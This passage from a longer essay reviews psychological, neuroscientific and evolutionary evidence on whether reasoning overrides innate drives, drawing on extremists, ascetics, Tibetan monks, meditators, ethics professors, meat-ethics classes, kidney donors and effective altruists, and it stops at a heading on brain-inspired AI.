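### Belonging, status and revenge

If ideas could persuade clever people without help from their innate drives, we would expect some to join violent movements alone, after reading the arguments, and to get nothing else out of it. The psychiatrist Marc Sageman studied the biographies of 172 Islamist militants for *Understanding Terror Networks* (2004) and found that about two thirds of those with known histories had joined through friends. Often they were lonely students abroad who became close before they became radical. Friends also introduce people to jobs and hobbies, so this is better evidence of how militants joined than of why, but it doesn't fit a purely intellectual conversion.

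Aum met its members' social needs thoroughly. They received holy names and rose through spiritual ranks, and Asahara later organised the sect like a government, with ministries for his favourites to run. A physicist who might have waited twenty years for a professorship could become a senior figure within a few years. The sect also had grievances. In 1990 Asahara and 24 followers stood for parliament and all lost, and he increasingly taught that the outside world was persecuting them. He also taught that killing people could send them to a better rebirth, so members could think of murder as a kindness. This unusual argument played a part, but it came from the man whose approval they wanted most.

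The American mathematician Ted Kaczynski is about the best example of a brilliant extremist who acted alone. He scored 167 on an IQ test as a child, entered Harvard at 16, and later lived alone in a cabin in Montana, from which he sent bombs that killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1995. In 1971, years before the first bomb, he wrote in his private journal that he did not claim to be acting for the good of humanity: "I act merely from a desire for revenge." Many readers of his 35,000-word argument against industrial society instead took it as proof that he had reasoned his way to murder.

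## Whether ascetics escape the reward system

Ascetics give up food, sex, comfort or company for an ideal, so they seem to be the clearest case of people overcoming their innate drives. For them to support the view that reasoning frees people from those drives, strong reasoners would have to be especially likely to become ascetics, and ascetics would have to go without innate reward rather than get it from another source. In this section, "on track" means following innate rewards, except in the discussion of monks and their families, where it refers to genetic fitness.

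### Intelligence and patience

There is very little direct evidence on whether intelligent people are more likely to become ascetics. A good study would test the intelligence of a large group of teenagers and find out decades later which of them had taken religious vows or chosen to live in poverty. So few people do either that a group of 5,000 might include only a handful. Testing current monks and nuns would be easier, but religious orders select and educate their members, so their scores would be hard to interpret.

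The nearest substitute is research on delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one must wait for it. *Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality* (Yeh, Myerson and Green, 2020) used data from 1,206 American adults who chose between imaginary sums, such as $100 today or $200 in a month. The immediate offer then fell to $50 for people who took the $100 and rose to $150 for those who preferred to wait. After five choices, the researchers could estimate the immediate sum that each person valued as much as $200 in a month.

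A common formula for such choices is V = A/(1 + kD), where V is the reward's value today, A is the amount, D is the delay and k is the person's impatience. If k is 0.01 per day, $200 in 30 days is worth 200/1.3, or about $154 today, so the person turns down $100 now. If k is 0.05, the $200 is worth $80 today, so the person takes the $100.

Intelligent people tend to be more patient. Shamosh and Gray (2008), in *Delay discounting and intelligence*, pooled 24 studies and found an average correlation of −0.23 between intelligence and the discounting of delayed rewards. At that correlation, people with an IQ of 145 would on average be about 0.7 standard deviations more patient than the general population, though about 24% would still be less patient than the average person.

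Yeh and colleagues object that more than half of those studies tested children, and that most of the others tested special groups such as psychiatric patients. But they found similar correlations between general intelligence and patience in their own sample, 0.21 for the smaller sum and 0.25 for the larger sum of $40,000. Income and education accounted for about a third of the link between patience and individual tests. The review *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice* cites other large studies with correlations between 0.17 and 0.31.

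*Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* (Thorpe, Cupertino and colleagues, 2025) analysed the DNA of 134,935 people and found a genetic correlation of −0.39 between discounting and intelligence, which means that genetic variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with patience. So do variants associated with anorexia, though more weakly (−0.19). Unlike asceticism, anorexia is an illness, but the finding suggests that patience may make prolonged self-denial easier, whatever its purpose.

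Waiting for a larger reward is different from renouncing reward. The patient person ends up with $200 and presumably enjoys spending it. The discounting task also can't detect the weaker desire for money that asceticism would require. If u is how much someone cares about money, the immediate offer is worth u × 100 and the delayed one u × 200/(1 + kD), where k is the discount rate these studies measure. Because u multiplies both, it doesn't affect which is larger, so a person who cares a tenth as much about money will make the same choices.

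Patience could still make a believer ascetic. Someone who fasts for the sake of heaven hasn't stopped seeking reward, but is willing to wait decades for it. If each year's delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, a reward 50 years away keeps about 60% of its value. If each year reduces it by 10%, it keeps only 0.5%. Patient people should therefore value the prospect of heaven much more, although intelligent people are somewhat less likely to believe in it.

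### Nietzsche's unmarried philosophers

Friedrich Nietzsche offered a different explanation of why thinkers renounce things. In the third essay of *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887), he argued that every animal instinctively seeks the conditions in which it can use its powers to the full, and hates whatever gets in the way. For a philosopher, he thought, those conditions are quiet, independence and freedom from obligations, and a family, a fortune or a public position would interfere with them. Philosophers speak well of poverty, humility and chastity because these clear the way for their strongest drive. Nietzsche compared them to athletes and jockeys, who abstain from sex to save their strength.

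On this account, a stronger drive, rather than reason, overrides the philosopher's other drives. The mathematician who turned down the bank's offer in Byrnes's version would fit Nietzsche's description quite well. But Nietzsche applied this explanation only to philosophers. He thought priests and their followers valued self-denial mainly because it gave their suffering meaning.

Nietzsche's evidence was a list of great philosophers who never married: Heraclitus, Plato, Descartes, Spinoza, Leibniz, Kant and Schopenhauer. He added that a married philosopher belongs in a comedy, and that Socrates had married ironically, to prove the point. By that reasoning, no married philosopher could count against his claim. He also left out Aristotle, Francis Bacon, Berkeley and Hegel, who all married. Even if only 15 of the 60 most famous philosophers had been single, he could still have listed seven of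 them.

A fair test would choose philosophers by the importance of their work before checking whether they married, then compare them with other men of their class and period. It would also need a better measure than marriage. Descartes had a daughter with a servant and Schopenhauer had several affairs, though neither married. For centuries, most fellows of Oxford and Cambridge colleges had to resign if they married, so a scholar there may have stayed single only to keep his job.

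Nietzsche's theory usefully predicts that thinkers will give up only what interferes with their work. Kant never married, but in his later years he had guests to dinner almost every day, which apparently didn't harm his writing. The theory is much less helpful for explaining ascetics who seek out pain, since wearing a hair shirt doesn't make it easier to think.

### Boys sent to the monastery

Relatives' children count toward genetic fitness, so celibate monks may be less off track than their own childlessness suggests. In *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022) studied Amdo Tibetans who farm and herd yaks and sheep in western China. Their 2017 survey of 530 households in 21 villages recorded 268 living monks. Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were not monks, and their wives had started having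 children about 1.3 years earlier. They had about as many children as men with no brothers. Fathers with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as other fathers.

The likely reason is inheritance. A monk receives no share of the family's land or animals, so his brothers inherit more, which helps them marry and raise children. A monk's social connections probably matter less, since men with a monk brother did no better than only sons.

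Who decides whether a boy becomes a monk matters a great deal. Suppose a boy gives up two children by entering the monastery, and his brother has three more as a result. Their parents gain one grandchild overall, but the boy's genetic fitness falls, because three nieces and nephews count as only 1.5 children of his own. If c is the number of children the monk forgoes and b is the number his brother gains, the parents benefit when b > c, but in the simplest case the boy benefits only when b > 2c. The full model by Micheletti and colleagues also accounts for men moving away and competing with their neighbours. In that model, parents always favour more celibacy than their sons do.

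In these villages the parents decided, or at least had a very strong influence. Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) report in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models* that families usually sent boys to the monastery between the ages of 7 and 10. They seldom sent the eldest, who generally inherited the household. Parents' reasons in Tibetan communities include poverty, keeping the herd undivided, religious merit and a child's own interest in monks. According to The Conversation, up to one boy in seven became a monk in the past. A younger son sent at eight did not become a monk by reasoning his way out of his drives, however intelligent he was.

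The claim that families gain from having a monk is less secure. In *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023) point out that one son with 1.75 times the usual number of children gives his parents fewer grandchildren than two sons with the usual number each. Micheletti and colleagues reply that younger brothers who don't become monks have few children anyway, 0.45 on average compared with 1.08 for firstborn men, so a firstborn and a younger brother would have 1.53 between them. They also estimate that a firstborn man whose only brother is a monk has 1.59 times as many children as one whose only brother isn't, which would give him about 1.7, more than the two brothers' combined 1.53.

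That would be a small gain for the family, but the survey included men born as late as 2000, who were about 17 at the time. Younger brothers had less time to start families, so the number of children they eventually have may be much closer to that of firstborn men. When the team compared only fathers with at least two sons, the estimate for grandchildren ranged from 14% fewer to 51% more for fathers of monks, which is too imprecise to be useful. The study makes it plausible that a monk reduces his family's number of descendants much less than one would expect, but it doesn't establish that he increases it.

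A wider comparison of 352 societies gives some support to the economic explanation. In *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026) found lifelong religious celibacy mainly in monogamous societies where people inherit wealth, especially land. Among societies with celibacy, monks were more common where the groom's family pays for a marriage, and nuns where the bride's family pays. Most of these links were uncertain, because only 44 societies could be used to compare monks with nuns. Celibacy was also concentrated in Buddhist and Christian societies, so religious tradition matters as well as household finances.

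To understand the monks' own motives, we would need to know why they stay as adults. Micheletti and colleagues mention several possible reasons. Families pay monks to perform rituals and bring them gifts of food and money, and villagers greatly respect them. A monk has given up sex and children, but he gets plenty of approval, which he could lose by leaving.

### Pleasure from meditation

Some ascetics may also be able to produce reward without outside help. The jhanas are eight Buddhist states of deep concentration, and meditators describe the first few as intensely pleasant. Hagerty, Isaacs and colleagues (2013), in *Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation*, scanned the brain of a 53-year-old man with about 6,000 hours of practice as he moved through the jhanas. In the second, which he compared to unwrapping the birthday present he most wanted, activity rose steeply in his nucleus accumbens,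 a part of the striatum that also responds to food, sex and money.

Hagerty and colleagues suggest that he may have set himself a series of tiny tasks, such as noticing the exact end of each breath, and felt rewarded each time he completed one. They also considered whether he might be rocking himself slightly or remembering happy scenes, but neither seems likely because areas involved in movement, sight and hearing were less active than at rest. Accumbens activity increased only moderately, considering how intense he said the pleasure was. They think a small reward signal may feel overwhelming when most of the brain is quiet.

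This was a study of one man. At the time, the researchers knew of nobody else in the United States who had the training and was willing to take part. He went through the states in a fixed order, for about two minutes each, so one distraction could have changed the results for any of them. His accumbens activity fell almost to its resting level in the third jhana, although he described that state as blissful too. The team didn't scan the first jhana, which he found the most intense, because it made his head move.

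A larger study does not clearly confirm the result. In *The neuroscience of highly stable, positive, and refined states of consciousness*, Yang, Potash and colleagues (2025) scanned 20 meditators with an average of about 20,500 hours of practice. They measured how closely activity at neighbouring points in the brain rises and falls together, which isn't the same as how active those points are. This measure was lower in the jhanas than when the meditators were counting backwards or recalling the past week, both in the orbitofrontal cortex, which helps to represent how pleasant things are, and in the substantia nigra, which contains many dopamine neurons. The man in the earlier study had shown more activity in part of the orbitofrontal cortex, but the studies don't strictly contradict each other because they measured different things.

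Prayer may have similar effects. *Reward, salience, and attentional networks are activated by religious experience* (Ferguson, Nielsen and colleagues, 2016) found that in 19 devout Mormons, activity in the nucleus accumbens increased one to three seconds before their spiritual feelings peaked. Mormons are not generally ascetics, but many ascetics pray for hours a day.

If these findings hold up, a hermit in a bare cell could get a lot of innate reward. A small reward every day might sustain his devotion, as pride sustained the campaigner who went to one meeting after another. Hagerty and colleagues note that animals that could easily reward themselves this way would neglect food and mates and soon die out. That may be why people need thousands of hours of practice to do it.

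### Giving money away in a scanner

Giving to charity is a mild form of renunciation and much easier to study than monastic life. In an experiment by Jorge Moll and colleagues (2006), people in a scanner decided whether to give money to real charities. According to the summary in *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression*, the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, was active both when people gave money and when they received it. Two other regions, the septal area and the subgenual cingulate, responded more to giving than to receiving.

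William Harbaugh and colleagues (2007) gave 19 women $100 each and scanned them while some of the money went to a food bank. Sometimes the women could choose whether to give, and sometimes the experimenters took the money like a tax. The main finding was that reward areas were active in both cases, but more so when the women chose to give (Mukherjee, 2013, *Concerns with attempts by neuroeconomics to answer the philosophical question*). Nobody can take much credit for paying a tax, so the response to compulsory payments looks more like Sympathy Reward than Approval Reward. The extra response to voluntary gifts might be pride, but it might also occur because people tend to give when they particularly like the cause.

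Approval also seems to play a part. *The Role of Self-Blaming Moral Emotions in Major Depression* cites a study in which the ventral striatum responded to social approval when people donated in front of others. In *Neural asymmetry in aligning with generous versus selfish descriptive norms*, Díaz-Gutiérrez, Boone and colleagues (2024) told people how much others had given. The more someone followed a selfish example, the less active their ventral striatum was, even though they kept more money.

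These experiments involve small sums that the researchers supplied. They are very different from giving a kidney to a stranger or living on alms.

### Why activity in a reward area doesn't reveal a motive

Activity in the striatum when people give is far from proof that they give because it feels good, partly because the striatum also responds to surprise, effort and the avoidance of losses. Suppose it is active in 80% of tasks in which people are seeking reward and 40% of tasks in which they aren't, and that the two kinds of task are equally common. If we see activity in the striatum, the probability that the person is seeking reward rises from 50% to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or 67%.

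Pleasure can follow from an act without being its purpose. A father who pulls his daughter out of a river feels enormous relief, but he jumped in to save her. He feels relieved only because he already cared about her. The eighteenth-century bishop Joseph Butler made this point against people who thought all motives were selfish.

A bigger difficulty is that, under the prediction-error rule, a choice can produce a positive δ without any innate reward, as with the scholar's grain-price tables. The dopamine neurons that seem to signal δ send much of their output to the striatum. So if Singer is right and a woman has come to value strangers' lives through argument alone, her striatum should still respond when she decides to donate. *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes* concludes from a similar experiment that people use the same general circuits to decide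 about gifts as they do for other rewards. That conclusion is compatible with every view in this debate, because it concerns how people make choices and not where their values came from.

Evidence that the strength of the brain's response predicts who gives would be more informative. Harbaugh's team found that women whose reward areas responded more strongly to the food bank's gains than to their own gave more often. The evidence from teenagers in *Neural reward related-reactions to monetary gains for self and charity* is mixed. Those whose nucleus accumbens responded more strongly to winning money for themselves donated slightly less (a correlation of −0.18), but their response to a charity's gains had no clear relationship with how much they gave.

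An experiment that changed reward directly would be better evidence than a scan, which can't show whether activity in the nucleus accumbens comes from the dopamine system or the opioid system. For example, researchers could give donors either a placebo or naltrexone, a drug that blocks some of the brain's opioid receptors and may dull pleasure. If the drug reduced giving but left other decisions about money unchanged, reward would probably be part of the motive.

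### Overridden or outweighed

Someone who keeps to a fast might have lost interest in food, might find the fast more rewarding than eating, or might be acting on a judgment that no reward supports. The first possibility doesn't fit what ascetics have written about themselves. Evagrius of Pontus, a learned monk who lived in the Egyptian desert in the fourth century, put gluttony and lust first in his list of the thoughts that torment monks, so the monks he advised evidently still wanted food and sex.

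To tell the other two possibilities apart, researchers would have to change the rewards and the reasons separately. Suppose food is worth 6 to a hungry monk, pride in fasting is worth 5, and the company of other fasting monks is worth 3. If he is following the larger reward, he fasts because 8 is more than 6, and he should start eating if the others leave, because only the 5 remains. If his judgment is overriding his hunger, he should go on fasting alone, but stop if someone convinces him that fasting does no good, even if his friends still admire him for it.

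This experiment happens naturally among monks. Some stop believing that renunciation leads to enlightenment but remain close to their teacher and companions. Others keep the belief but fall out with everyone in the monastery. If reasoning sustains their way of life, the first group should be more likely to give it up. Byrnes would expect the second group to be more likely to give it up. Buddhist monks would be better subjects than Christian ones, because a Christian who stops believing in God also loses an imagined observer whose approval he wanted.

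Neither result would be conclusive for an individual monk. One who keeps fasting alone may be imagining his old teacher's approval, and one who leaves after losing his faith may have taken pride in being right. Researchers would need to ask many monks about their beliefs, friendships and heroes before any doubts arose, and then follow them for years.

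## Whether moral reflection changes values and conduct

Everyone has to decide how much strangers matter compared with family and friends. If Singer is right that careful reasoning leads to impartial concern, we would expect better reasoners to hold more impartial values than other people and to act on them. In this section, "on track" means decent by standards we would endorse, unless we name another standard.

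### Reasoning ability and moral dilemmas

Psychologists have mostly studied moral judgment with imaginary dilemmas, such as whether to push a man to his death to save five people from a runaway train. They call accepting the sacrifice the utilitarian answer, because fewer people die. According to a well-known theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene, people refuse because of a quick emotional reaction, and need deliberate reasoning to overcome it. If so, better reasoners should give more utilitarian answers.

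But someone might accept the sacrifice because they have weighed five lives against one, or because killing doesn't bother them much. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020), in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, used pairs of dilemmas to tell these apart. One dilemma asks whether researchers may sacrifice animals to find a life-saving drug, and its twin asks whether they may do so to develop a cosmetic for smooth skin. A person who cares about consequences will tend to answer the two differently, while a person who can't accept harm will reject both. If R₁ is the share of harms someone rejects when the benefit is trivial, and R₂ is the share they reject when it is large, the usual formulas are:

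U = R₁ − R₂

D = R₂ / (1 − U)

U measures concern for consequences and D measures aversion to causing harm. Suppose Anna and Boris each accept six out of ten harms that bring large benefits, so R₂ is 0.4 for both. Anna rejects nine out of ten harms that bring trivial benefits, which gives her a U of 0.5 and a D of 0.8. Boris rejects only five out of ten, so his U is 0.1 and his D is 0.44. A test that used only the large-benefit dilemmas would score them as equally utilitarian, even though Boris accepts those harms mostly because he is less averse to causing harm.

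Patil and colleagues ran eight studies with 4,204 people. They measured reasoning with logic problems, puzzles with tempting wrong answers, questionnaires about how much people enjoy thinking, and games that show whether a player plans ahead or repeats whatever was rewarded last time. With ordinary dilemmas, the evidence for a link between reasoning and utilitarian answers was inconclusive. With the paired dilemmas, better reasoners gave more weight to consequences and were no less averse to harm. This is good evidence against the suspicion that clever people give utilitarian answers because they care less about harm.

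The evidence that reasoning causes people to give utilitarian answers is weaker. Patil and colleagues list 12 papers in which people gave fewer utilitarian answers when hurried or distracted, or more when prompted to think, and 10 in which these conditions made no clear difference. They also cite a study in which people who were better at logic problems showed both more concern for consequences and more aversion to harm. PsyPost's *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* describes three experiments by Nyx Ng and colleagues in which thinking about reasons made people more responsive to moral rules. So reflection may strengthen whichever moral considerations a person already recognises.

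### Sacrificing one person and caring about everyone

*Beyond Sacrificial Harm* separates two parts of utilitarianism. Instrumental harm is the willingness to hurt some people to help more. Impartial beneficence is the belief that we should help others as much as we can, without favouring ourselves, our families or our friends. A strict utilitarian accepts both, but in most people they are quite separate attitudes. Someone might be willing to push a person off a bridge to save five others and still never give money to strangers. Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, cite research in which supporters of impartial beneficence valued close and distant people equally, while supporters of instrumental harm preferred to empathise with some groups over others.

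Singer predicts that reasoning leads people toward impartial beneficence. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test impartial beneficence directly, so their result is little evidence for or against his prediction.

A more relevant study, *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2026), compared 176 ordinary adults with 65 people who had given an organ to a stranger and 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find ways of doing the most good. Among the ordinary adults, better reasoners thought more highly of people who helped distant strangers when this did more good than helping someone close. But they were not clearly more impartial in their own attitudes about whom to help. Empathy predicted those attitudes in all three groups.

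The study also examined whether the effect of reasoning depends on empathy. Among ordinary adults with high empathy, better reasoners cared more about doing as much good as possible, while among those with low empathy, better reasoners cared less. If this is right, good reasoning alone doesn't move people up Singer's escalator, and it moves some of them down. But the researchers looked for such combinations in 21 analyses and found only a handful, when chance alone would produce about one. The pattern needs to be tested in a larger sample before anyone relies on it.

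### Ethics professors

Professional ethicists spend decades on moral arguments, so they should behave unusually well if reflection improves conduct. *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2014) compared 198 ethicists with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. Schwitzgebel and Rust asked about their views and behaviour on eight matters: paying dues to academic societies, voting, keeping in touch with their mothers, eating meat, donating blood and organs, answering students' emails, giving to charity and filling in questionnaires honestly. For some of these, they could check the answers against actual behaviour.

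Ethicists held somewhat stricter views on several issues, but Schwitzgebel (2011) reported in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* that they did not behave significantly better than both comparison groups on any of them. Their conduct matched their opinions best on voting and worst on charity, the issue Singer cares about most. The researchers also sent the professors emails that appeared to come from students. According to BioEdge, ethicists answered 62% of them and professors outside philosophy 58%, a difference that could be due to chance. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' emails answered about 64% of these.

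Opinions differed most over meat. About 60% of ethicists, 45% of other philosophers and 19% of professors in other fields thought it was wrong to eat beef or pork regularly. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the professors in other fields.

Philipp Schönegger and a colleague repeated the study with 417 German-speaking professors, according to Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us?* (2019). Ethicists again behaved much like everyone else on most issues, but this time they reported eating less meat.

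Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, see their results as a challenge to the idea that explicit reasoning has much power over moral conduct. The results do challenge that idea, but the comparison has two limits. First, all three groups consist of professors, who are nearly all intelligent, so the comparison tests the effect of years spent on ethics, not of reasoning ability. Second, people choose to become ethicists. If those who find it hard to behave well are more interested in moral questions, studying ethics might have raised their conduct to the level of their colleagues'.

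### A class on eating meat

Researchers can avoid that problem by deciding at random who hears an argument. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer (2020), in *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?*, randomly assigned 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes to one of two topics. Half read an article on the ethics of eating meat, and half read one on charitable giving. They could also watch a related video, and then discussed the topic for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant. Afterwards, 43% of the students assigned to the meat topic agreed that eating factory-farmed meat was unethical, compared with 29% of those assigned to charitable giving.

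The researchers also obtained campus food receipts for 495 of the students, so they didn't have to rely on what students said they ate. Among purchases large enough to be a meal, the share containing meat fell from 52% to 45% in the group that had studied the ethics of eating meat, and stayed at 52% in the other group. Daily Nous' *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior* reported no sign of a return to old habits during the two months of data. The fall of about 13% in the share of meals with meat could mean that every student in that group skipped roughly one meat meal in seven or eight, or that one student in seven or eight gave up meat entirely.

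In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2021), another 730 students read and discussed an argument for vegetarianism by the philosopher James Rachels. Half also watched a video with footage from factory farms. Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical rose from 37% to 54%, whether or not students had seen the video. Receipts were available for only 113 students. According to a Faunalytics article with the same title, the share of their purchases containing meat fell from 29.7% to 23%, and among their larger purchases it fell from 50.7% to 41.8%. Similar students who weren't taking the class bought as much meat as before.

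The video seemed to affect what students bought but not their opinions. If so, an argument was enough to change their opinions, but seeing the animals helped change what they bought, as we would expect if people need Sympathy Reward to act. With so few receipts in each half, this is only weak evidence. Results also varied between teaching assistants, who suspected that social pressure had played a part. A student might order the falafel to win a teaching assistant's good opinion, at least while classmates are watching.

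A more informative study would randomly assign students to an argument without footage, footage without an argument, both or neither. If Singer is right, students who only read the argument should buy less meat, and the best reasoners among them should cut back the most.

### Why students changed and professors didn't

These results can be reconciled because a survey of 198 ethicists and 167 other professors is too small to reliably detect an effect the size of the one in the classroom. Chance could easily move the difference between two such groups by 10 percentage points. The ethicists were 8 points less likely than professors outside philosophy to have eaten mammal meat at dinner, which is about the same as the fall in the students' purchases. The comparison with other philosophers doesn't match the classroom result, but other philosophers also read a lot of moral philosophy.

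The students also heard a case for one conclusion, and they could act on it simply by choosing a different dish. Ethicists study the arguments on every side of many questions, and someone who knows five objections to vegetarianism can always use one to justify eating meat. Ethics also has no widely accepted argument that professors should answer more emails, so we have little reason to expect ethicists to answer more than anyone else.

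Habits may also explain some of the difference. The students were choosing food for themselves, many for the first time, while most professors had formed their habits decades earlier. I suspect that moral arguments change conduct mainly when they are new to the person and recommend something specific and easy. That is much less than Singer hoped for, because real impartiality requires people to give up a lot.

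### People who give a kidney to a stranger

In 2021, 473 people in the United States gave a kidney to someone they didn't know. Abigail Marsh, a psychologist at Georgetown University, has studied such donors for years. Georgetown University Medical Center's *Brain Structure of Kidney Donors May Make Them More Altruistic* (2014) describes her first brain-imaging study of them, in which 19 donors and 20 other people looked at fearful, angry and neutral faces. The donors' right amygdala, a region that responds to emotion, was larger on average and reacted more strongly to fearful faces. The donors were also relatively better at recognising fearful expressions. People with psychopathic traits tend to show the opposite pattern.

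In *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress*, donors waited for and then felt pain in a scanner, and also watched a stranger do the same. Their brain activity during the stranger's fear resembled the activity during their own fear more closely than it did in other people. In a later study, donors chose between keeping money and sharing it. Georgetown University's *The Neuroscience Behind Superhuman Acts of Generosity* reports that regions involved in valuing other people's welfare responded differently in donors, and that donors did not seem to be suppressing a selfish urge. Like the scans of people giving to charity, these scans can't settle where a motive came from, and the researchers scanned the donors only after they had donated. But nothing in the scans suggests that donors used cold calculation to override ordinary feeling.

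Donors' choices fit this picture. In Rhoads, Vekaria and colleagues (2023), in *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations*, participants imagined a list of the 100 people closest to them and decided how much money they would give up for various people on it. Most people follow a curve like the one for delayed rewards:

v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

Here v is the amount they would give up, V₀ is roughly what they would give up for the closest person, N is the recipient's place on the list, and k measures how fast their generosity declines. If V₀ is $85 and k is 0.06, a person would give up about $12 for the hundredth person on the list. Rhoads and colleagues estimated that k was about a quarter as large in people who had given a kidney to a stranger as in the comparison group. If k were 0.015, the amount would be $34.

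The study included 347 people who had made rare sacrifices, among them kidney donors, heroic rescuers and aid workers, and a comparison group of 207. The altruists stood out mainly for modesty, reluctance to exploit others, generosity to distant people and calmness in emergencies. They did not consistently describe themselves as more empathetic, although Law and colleagues' organ donors did. Skill at puzzles with tempting wrong answers was not among the traits that best identified altruists. Altruists were also less likely than the comparison group to have a college education (73% against 88%).

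Law and colleagues found no general advantage in reasoning among donors either. Donors did worse than ordinary adults on one set of puzzles, did better on another, and enjoyed thinking to a similar degree. Yet Amormino and colleagues compared 61 kidney donors with 58 similar people and found that the donors endorsed impartial beneficence more strongly but were no more willing to accept instrumental harm. The donors apparently reached Singer's conclusion about strangers without being better at following arguments.

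Harold Mintz, for example, gave a kidney to a stranger in 2000. His father had died of a cancer that doctors found too late. In 1988 he met a couple in a shopping mall who were looking for a bone marrow donor for their daughter. He had his blood tested but wasn't a match, and he later saw the daughter's obituary. Years afterwards, he saw a telephone number in the credits of a film about a kidney donation and called to ask whether someone would die that week if he didn't donate. He learned from the call where his help was needed, but he already cared. He also rejects the word "selfless", saying, "I got tons from what I did."

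Not every donor is like him. *Choosing Not to Eat Meat* notes that altruists' explanations range from religious faith to explicit utilitarian arguments. But people can be wrong about their own motives, and sensitivity to others' distress appears well before anyone can follow an argument. *The neurodevelopmental precursors of altruistic behavior in infancy* found that the way babies looked at fearful faces at seven months predicted how readily they helped an adult at fourteen months.

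### Effective altruists

Effective altruists are a better test of Singer's account, because many of them say arguments like his changed their lives. They are also highly educated. About 30% of survey respondents who attended university went to one of the 25 top-ranked universities. In Law and colleagues' study, effective altruists enjoyed thinking more than ordinary adults did and scored higher on both sets of reasoning puzzles.

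They also act on their beliefs, at least by their own report:

| | Effective altruists | Organ donors | Ordinary adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of income given to charity | 15.6% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| Reasoning, compared with ordinary adults | Better | Mixed | – |
| Empathy, compared with ordinary adults | Similar or slightly lower | Higher on most measures | – |

Effective altruists varied widely in how much they gave. The standard deviation was 18 percentage points, which is larger than the average, so a minority who give a great deal must be raising the average. People who volunteer for a study of altruism may also be more generous than other members of the movement.

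Effective altruists have roughly ordinary levels of empathy, so unusually strong sympathy can't explain their giving. This is the best evidence here that argument makes a difference. But argument may work by redirecting sympathy that people already have. For example, someone who would gladly pay to save a child next door learns that the same money could save several children abroad, and sends it there. Among effective altruists, those with more empathy had more impartial attitudes and, in an experiment, chose effective charities more often. If argument had created their concern, their level of empathy should have mattered less.

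Among the effective altruists, the best reasoners gave a smaller share of their income than the others did, and the same was true of ordinary adults in one of the analyses. Law and colleagues suggest that reasoning may affect where people give more than it affects how much they give. Other explanations are possible, such as able members taking low-paid jobs at charities, a contribution that the income figures would not include. Even so, the finding is the opposite of what Singer's account predicts.

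Personal contacts as well as arguments have influenced the movement's members. These contacts were especially important in drawing in the members who are now most involved, as Byrnes would expect if people take up demanding ideals from those they admire. A ten-year study of teenagers, like the one that could test Byrnes's account, might separate the effects of personal contacts from those of arguments.

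People who lack sympathy would provide an even clearer test, because if reasoning could create concern for strangers, some of the highly intelligent ones should have acquired it. Amormino and colleagues found that people who scored higher on meanness endorsed impartial beneficence less, but did not check whether this was also true of the best reasoners.

### Drift or improvement

Most people admire someone who gives a kidney to a stranger, and many admire someone who gives 15% of their income to distant villages, even though both acts are mistakes by the standard of genetic fitness. Drifting away from what our innate drives evolved to achieve can therefore be an improvement, in the sense that it brings someone closer to values we endorse.

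People who have changed their values almost always endorse the result, so their approval doesn't show that the change was an improvement. An Aum scientist who had come to see murder as a kindness approved of his new values as sincerely as a student who had given up meat. People's earlier values are no better a test, because a man raised to own slaves would have been appalled to learn that he would one day free them.

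It is more useful to ask how the change came about, and whether the person would still accept the argument after hearing the best case against it, checking the facts and spending a year away from the people who taught it. The students in Schwitzgebel's classes could dispute the argument and then buy whatever they liked, whereas Asahara's followers depended on him for their rank, friends and hope of enlightenment. This test can expose bad reasoning, but someone who began with cruel values might pass it and still be cruel.

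It also matters who is harmed by a mistake. A kidney donor who misjudges the good he is doing loses his own kidney, but when someone who accepts instrumental harm is mistaken, another person dies for nothing. Counting only lives, killing one person to save five is expected to save as many as it kills if the forecast has a one-in-five chance of being right, and people who feel certain about such forecasts are often wrong. We therefore need less evidence to welcome a change towards impartial beneficence than a change towards instrumental harm.

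*Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025) found that effective altruists endorsed both impartial beneficence and instrumental harm more than organ donors or ordinary adults did. Effective altruists and organ donors both extended moral concern to a wider range of people and other living things than ordinary adults did. Byrnes expects strong sympathy to make people accept harmful means only if they care little about approval, but nobody has measured how much the donors care about approval.

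Effective altruists also gave less weight to family loyalty than either of the other groups. Critics of the movement worry that people who care equally about everyone will neglect those closest to them. This worry seems mistaken for kidney donors. *Close relationship partners of impartial altruists do not report diminished relationship quality* found no sign of neglect when researchers asked the people closest to the donors. There is no comparable evidence for effective altruists.

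If a father in the movement spent less on his daughter to save strangers' children, Singer would probably count it as an improvement, provided she still had what she needed. Other parents would call it drift, and they could defend their view just as consistently. Greater intelligence would help both sides work out how many children the money could save, but it might not bring them closer to agreeing on what he owes his daughter.

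## What the human evidence means for AI with brain-inspired drives

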